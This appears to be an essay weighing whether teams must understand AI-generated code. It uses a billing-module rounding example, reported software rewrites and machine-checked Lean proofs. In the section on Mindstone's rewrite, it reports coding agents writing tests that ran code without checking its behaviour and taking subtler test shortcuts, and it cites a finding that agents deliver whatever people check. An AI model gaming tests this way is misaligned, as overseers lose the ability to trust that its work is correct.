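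Programmers call the broader practice spec-driven development. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, distinguishes three levels. Spec-first teams write a specification before the code, spec-anchored teams keep the two consistent afterwards, and spec-as-source teams edit only the specification. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out that goals a developer states only in a chat are lost when the session ends, so even the first level helps with intent debt.

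For a small demonstration in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had an AI write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code turned the specification into a working program. That program then produced another working version of itself from the same specification. Monperrus checked both programs by hand. He concludes that reviewers should study the specification instead of the code, because an error in the specification will reappear in every version.

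### Where the compiler comparison fails

A programming language has rules about what each program means. For a given program and input, the rules determine which results are allowed, and a correct compiler meets this condition:

results of the compiled program ⊆ results the language allows for the source program

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A programmer who understands her source code therefore knows what the machine instructions will do without reading them.

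No such rules determine what a request to "charge subscribers every month" means. Someone who subscribes on 31 January might next pay on 28 February, on 1 March, or on 2 March if the program counts 30 days. All three dates fit the request, so the agent has to choose one, and the developer can't tell from the request which date it chose.

A language model that always produced the same code, as a compiler does, would still have picked a date that the developer didn't specify. The common objection that a model can give a different answer each time therefore matters less than it seems. The developer can add the date to the specification, then the rules for leap years and failed payments. But Treude quotes the software consultant Servile's warning that specifications precise enough for this "start looking suspiciously like code". Maintaining them could take as much work as maintaining the code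 did.

Compilers have faults too, and C leaves the results of some programming mistakes undefined. Programmers trust compilers partly because millions of people use the same one, so someone else has usually found a fault first. When AI generates a new billing module for one company, no other users have had a chance to find its faults.

Haldar accepts that most agent-written code still needs supervision, but he doubts that people are good at supervising it. He cites a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants, where automation had left people with only the rare, difficult cases. Incident tools may now be doing the same to engineers. In his view, programmers are now in the worst position, because agents do enough of the work to distance people from the code but are not reliable enough to trust. His doubt about human supervision is a good reason not to rely on human review alone,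 but it doesn't make unread code safer.

The comparison with managers has a similar gap. The shop's owner can leave the refund code to Amina because Amina understands it and can answer questions about it next year. If Amina has only approved an agent's work, the owner is relying on someone who can't explain the code either.

### Regenerating a billing module

Suppose the shop wants to offer annual subscriptions and has an agent write a new billing module. The agent gets the specification, the tests and the data formats that other programs use, but not the old code. The specification has one sentence on tax: "Add 20% tax to each invoice, rounded to the nearest cent."

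The sentence fits both the old module, which calculated and rounded the tax on each invoice line before adding up the results, and the new one, which adds up the lines first and rounds once.

| Invoice | Tax, old module | Tax, new module |
|---|---|---|
| One line of €9.99 (in the tests) | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| Two lines of €10.00 (in the tests) | €4.00 | €4.00 |
| Three lines of €0.99 (not in the tests) | €0.60 | €0.59 |

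On the third invoice, the tax on each of the three lines is €0.198. The old module rounded each to €0.20, for a total of €0.60. The new one takes 20% of the €2.97 subtotal, which is €0.594, and rounds it to €0.59.

The new module passes every test, and the shop uses it for its invoices at the end of the month. Several business customers have accounting software that recalculates the tax line by line and pays automatically if the total matches to the cent. Some totals no longer match, so those payments wait until somebody looks at them. Years earlier, one of these customers had asked for rounding by line, and a developer had made the change in two minutes without writing it down.

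A week later, a customer returns three €0.99 items she bought before the switch. She paid €3.57, but the new module recalculates the total and refunds €3.56. Restoring the old module would not fully solve the problem, because the database now contains invoices calculated in two ways, and any future version will have to handle both.

Programmers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. If enough people use a system, someone will come to depend on each thing it observably does, whether or not anyone promised it. Chad Fowler is enthusiastic about regenerating code, but he describes the same danger in *The Implementation Remembers* (2026). He warns that many of the odd timeouts and special cases in old code date from a failure or a customer's request that everyone has since forgotten. They often look like junk, so an agent asked to tidy the code may remove them.

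Reading the code might not have helped the shop. A developer comparing the two modules could have noticed that the rounding had moved and decided that the new version was neater. It would have been safer to run last year's invoices through both modules and list every total that differed, which can be done without reading any code. But somebody would still have to decide which totals were right, and the comparison couldn't check annual subscriptions, because the old module doesn't have them.

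The example also shows why a system can be hard to replace even when its code is easy to write. Treude describes four factors that the engineer Kanat-Alexander uses to judge whether software is disposable: how much harm a failure would do, how many people and systems depend on it, how much effort it takes to rewrite, and how much effort it takes to maintain. Agents mainly reduce the effort of rewriting. The shop still has to check the new module, connect it to other programs and keep the old invoices usable. Fowler accepts that teams can't regenerate a shared data format on their own, because every service that uses it has to change at the same time.

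### Attempts to regenerate real software

Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes the largest published example, a rewrite of the training company's own software. Its small team was responsible for 86 connected services, with about 500,000 lines of code that no one on the team had written. In about two weeks, AI agents replaced the services with a single program of 231,000 lines in another programming language. Two AI models had estimated that people would need six or seven months.

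The team treated the old system as the specification, including its bugs. Agents wrote tests that could run against both versions, and any difference in the results meant that the new version was wrong. The agents had been told to run as much of the code as possible, so their first tests ran it without checking what it did. The team deleted them all and built a framework that fails any test that doesn't check every database change, message and reply. Agents then found subtler shortcuts. In one service, the tests accepted any value for 108 items, although 57 of these never varied, so the tests could have checked them.

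Mindstone reports that nothing stopped working when it switched over. This is good evidence that a team can replace code it doesn't understand, though, as Treude notes, passing the same tests proves only that the two versions agree in the cases tested. The company also made its task easier by keeping its database and forbidding improvements. It says the method works only if a team can define what "correct" means, and the old system supplied that definition. The shop could have used the method to find its rounding rule but not to design annual subscriptions.

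Mindstone replaced its code once, but Treude uses "regeneration" to mean replacing code repeatedly. He found one experiment of that kind, in which Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. Each version passed all 37 evaluations. The records that made this possible were 805 lines long, more than three times the length of the module. Larger modules might need proportionally shorter records, but here the people responsible had more to maintain than before.

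Without good records, the results are much worse. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had AI models write documents about 29 Python libraries, working from a map of how each library's parts depended on each other and files such as the project's introduction. A coding agent then rebuilt each library from the documents, a list of the names the tests would use, and 30% of the tests. The rebuilt libraries passed 33.7% of the hidden tests when the only document was a statement of the library's purpose, and 35.8% when the agent also had requirements and an architecture, a difference that could be chance. The extra documents brought the structure closer to the original, but they seem to have contained little about what the code had to do.

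A stronger agent would probably have done better, since this one used a small model, ran out of steps in 69% of its attempts, and passed only about half of the tests it could see. The documents also came from an AI's reading of the project, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent could do with a specification written by people who know the software well.

New software has no old version to compare with, so its tests have to come from the specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write such tests for 165 open-source applications and counted how many planted faults the tests caught. The best agent's tests caught 55%, and four of the six agents scored less than 40%. Programs that the same agents built from the same specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests, so the agents were better at writing software than at checking it. Weak tests matter because, according to *Building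 to the Test* (2026), agents tend to deliver whatever people check, even if those people asked for something else.

Treude suggests experiments that vary which records an agent receives, to see how leaving each one out affects its work. A company could try this on its own billing module by withholding one document at a time from the agent and comparing the invoices the module then produces.

### Taking part, and answering for the result

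Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, thinks the best reason to understand code is to contribute ideas to the project, rather than to check the agent's work. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) agrees that agents are getting better at verifying their own work, but argues that a project takes many rounds with an agent and that a person's next idea depends on the concepts she already has. He calls this "understanding to participate". Willison (2026), who heard Litt's talk, helped spread the phrase.

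A developer who knows that the billing module taxes each invoice line separately can see that the shop could easily sell books and toys with different tax rates on one invoice. If she knows only that the module produces totals, she may not think of offering this, or may promise it without knowing whether it is hard to build.

Willison doesn't apply this to all code. If a feature fetches some data and displays it, he can guess how it works and glance at the code to be sure. He worries about the core of an application, because people can't confidently plan new features around something they don't understand.

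Litt also has agents help him learn. They explain each change, starting with the background, and write a five-question quiz that he has to pass before he sends the code to anyone. When Claude wrote a script to move his website to a new framework, he couldn't judge whether it was right, so he had Claude build a control panel that let him carry out the move one step at a time and watch the site change. He thinks he learned about as much as he would have by doing the move by hand, in much less time. He didn't test this, but if agents can make code this much quicker to learn, teams have less reason to leave it unread.

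His argument is weaker for owners who are happy to choose among an agent's proposals. They need to know what each proposal would do for their customers, but not how the code works. The argument also depends on people wanting to shape the software themselves, and they may not want to when the software is a tool that shrinks photos.

Responsibility for code is harder to hand over. In Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, Marty Lamb argues that anyone who builds software also takes on responsibility for its security, faults and upkeep, so teams should ask whether they want to own a program before having an agent write it. According to the summary of Osmani's 2026 AI Engineer talk, *Choose the work, own the verdict*, people likewise remain answerable for whatever ships.

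Being answerable for something doesn't always require knowing how it works. An airline is responsible for its passengers' safety without having designed the engines, but it relies on the manufacturer's engineers, who understand them, and on independent certification. The shop has no such engineers or certification for its billing module. If a tax inspector asks how the shop calculated an invoice, an agent can draft the answer, but whoever signs it should be able to tell whether it is true.

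### Four levels of understanding

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "understand the code" to mean different things. It helps to separate four levels.

| Level | Example in the billing module | Who thinks people still need it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the shop charges as it does, and for whom | Everyone discussed here |
| Interfaces | What other programs and customers can rely on | Fowler, and critics of regeneration |
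| Architecture | Which part calculates tax and which part sends invoices | Litt, for taking part in the design |
| Lines | The rounding happens inside the loop | Those who want careful review of all code |

Fowler wants people to forget the lines and structure inside each module, but he considers choosing the boundaries between modules a central skill. Lamb wants people to be able to examine the parts of a piece of software at whatever level they need, though he doesn't ask developers to know every line either. The two would disagree mostly about whether people can ignore what is inside a module.

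Mario Zechner, who created the coding agent Pi, is stricter. In a passage quoted by Willison, he advises people to write the architecture by hand and let agents produce only as much code each day as they can review. *The Z/L Continuum* (Volkov, 2026) contrasts him with Ryan Lopopolo, whose team at OpenAI built a million-line codebase without writing any of it by hand. Volkov wants to check the whole system instead of lines of code. One of his methods is shadow mode, in which a new version runs alongside the old one but nobody acts on its results. A month in shadow mode would have revealed the shop's missing cents before any customer saw them.

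The compiler analogy supports ignoring only the lowest level. C programmers who never look at machine instructions usually know their C code well, because they made their decisions in it. By the same reasoning, people who make their decisions in a specification need to know it as well as those programmers know their C code.

The rounding rule belongs to more than one level. It was a detail in one line of code, but customers had come to rely on it, which made it part of the interface. A team that knew only its documented interfaces would have missed it.

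### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematics offers the best case for trusting unread work. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

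Two things made this possible. The first was an exact statement of what Alpöge had to prove. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained one, which Loeffler and Stoll had described the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Experts had examined that statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

The second was a small trusted checker, called a kernel, which applies the rules of logic to each step of a proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted this proof. Two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

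People still had to understand the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a reader has to check for the hypothesis and its extensions, and explains how one of them could have been wrong. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Zeta has no value at the number 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. An early version of the statement didn't exclude this point. If the assigned value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a trivial reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but it took two mathematicians to notice it because no kernel could have detected it.

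On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the first. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it with six kernels, all of which accepted it. The conditions for regenerating the code were ideal because the theorems hadn't changed and no customer depended on how the first version proved them.

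Mathematicians are nevertheless working hard to understand the proof. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is using AI to write a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language. The second draft is 265 pages long, and thirteen steps still have to be written up. He has no doubt that the proof is correct, but people who want to use its ideas on other problems need to know what those ideas are, as Litt argued.

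### How far ordinary software can go the same way

Kernels can check programs as well as theorems. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, an AI converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, into Lean and proved that it works. The theorem covers every compression level and every input smaller than one gigabyte, and its content is roughly:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

No set of tests could cover so many inputs. But the theorem guarantees only that no data is lost. A program that left the data unchanged both times would also satisfy this equation, so people need other evidence that the files get smaller.

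Agents can also look for properties to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies a codebase, writes specifications for it and proves theorems about it with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Since the system writes its own specifications, someone still has to check whether it proved the properties that matter.

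*AgentModernize*, a paper on replacing old business software, calls complete proofs intractable for most real systems and notes that programmers rely on lighter checks, such as comparing the outputs of different versions. AI has become much better at proofs since the paper appeared in May 2026, so the checker and the labour of writing proofs may soon stop being the obstacle.

An exact specification will be harder to get. An agent could validly prove that the shop's new billing module adds 20% tax and rounds it to the nearest cent, but the customers' payments would still fail because the specification didn't include their rule. Someone who knew the rule could add it in one line. Other requirements depend on facts that no proof about the program can establish, such as whether Visa has changed its limit on payment retries since the team wrote it down.

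### When each side would be right

A team can leave code unread if it can state the software's correct behaviour exactly or compare it with a trusted version. Mesh Intelligence's *Dude, Where's My Code?* describes a programmer who regenerates a sorting tool and checks it against GNU sort, an established program. He has no mental model of its internals and has never needed one. The checks also need to be independent of the agent that wrote the code, and the team needs to be able to undo a mistake before it spreads to customers or stored data. Under these conditions, reading every line would probably be a poor use of a developer's time.

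They would be wrong about the billing module as it stands, because some of its rules are unwritten, mistakes end up in permanent records, and the shop keeps asking for features that no earlier version had. If the shop recorded each rule it discovered, replayed old invoices and ran new versions in shadow mode, it could safely forget more of the code, but only because somebody had learned what customers rely on.

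There is a stronger argument for requiring people to understand AI-maintained code than against it wherever they want to decide what the software becomes, however reliable agents get. For most code, though, they need to understand its purpose, interfaces and architecture rather than every line. A team may also need to understand the individual lines if a small mistake could do serious harm and the team has no better way to detect one.

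Moving decisions into a specification helps only if people understand the specification. Monperrus recommends at most 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. He also cites Attractor, a project by the company StrongDM with a specification of about 34,900 words. At the pace his limit implies, 100 words a minute, reading it once would take nearly six hours. If agents write a specification that long and a team approves it after skimming the headings, the team will have as much comprehension debt as before, but about the specification instead of the code.
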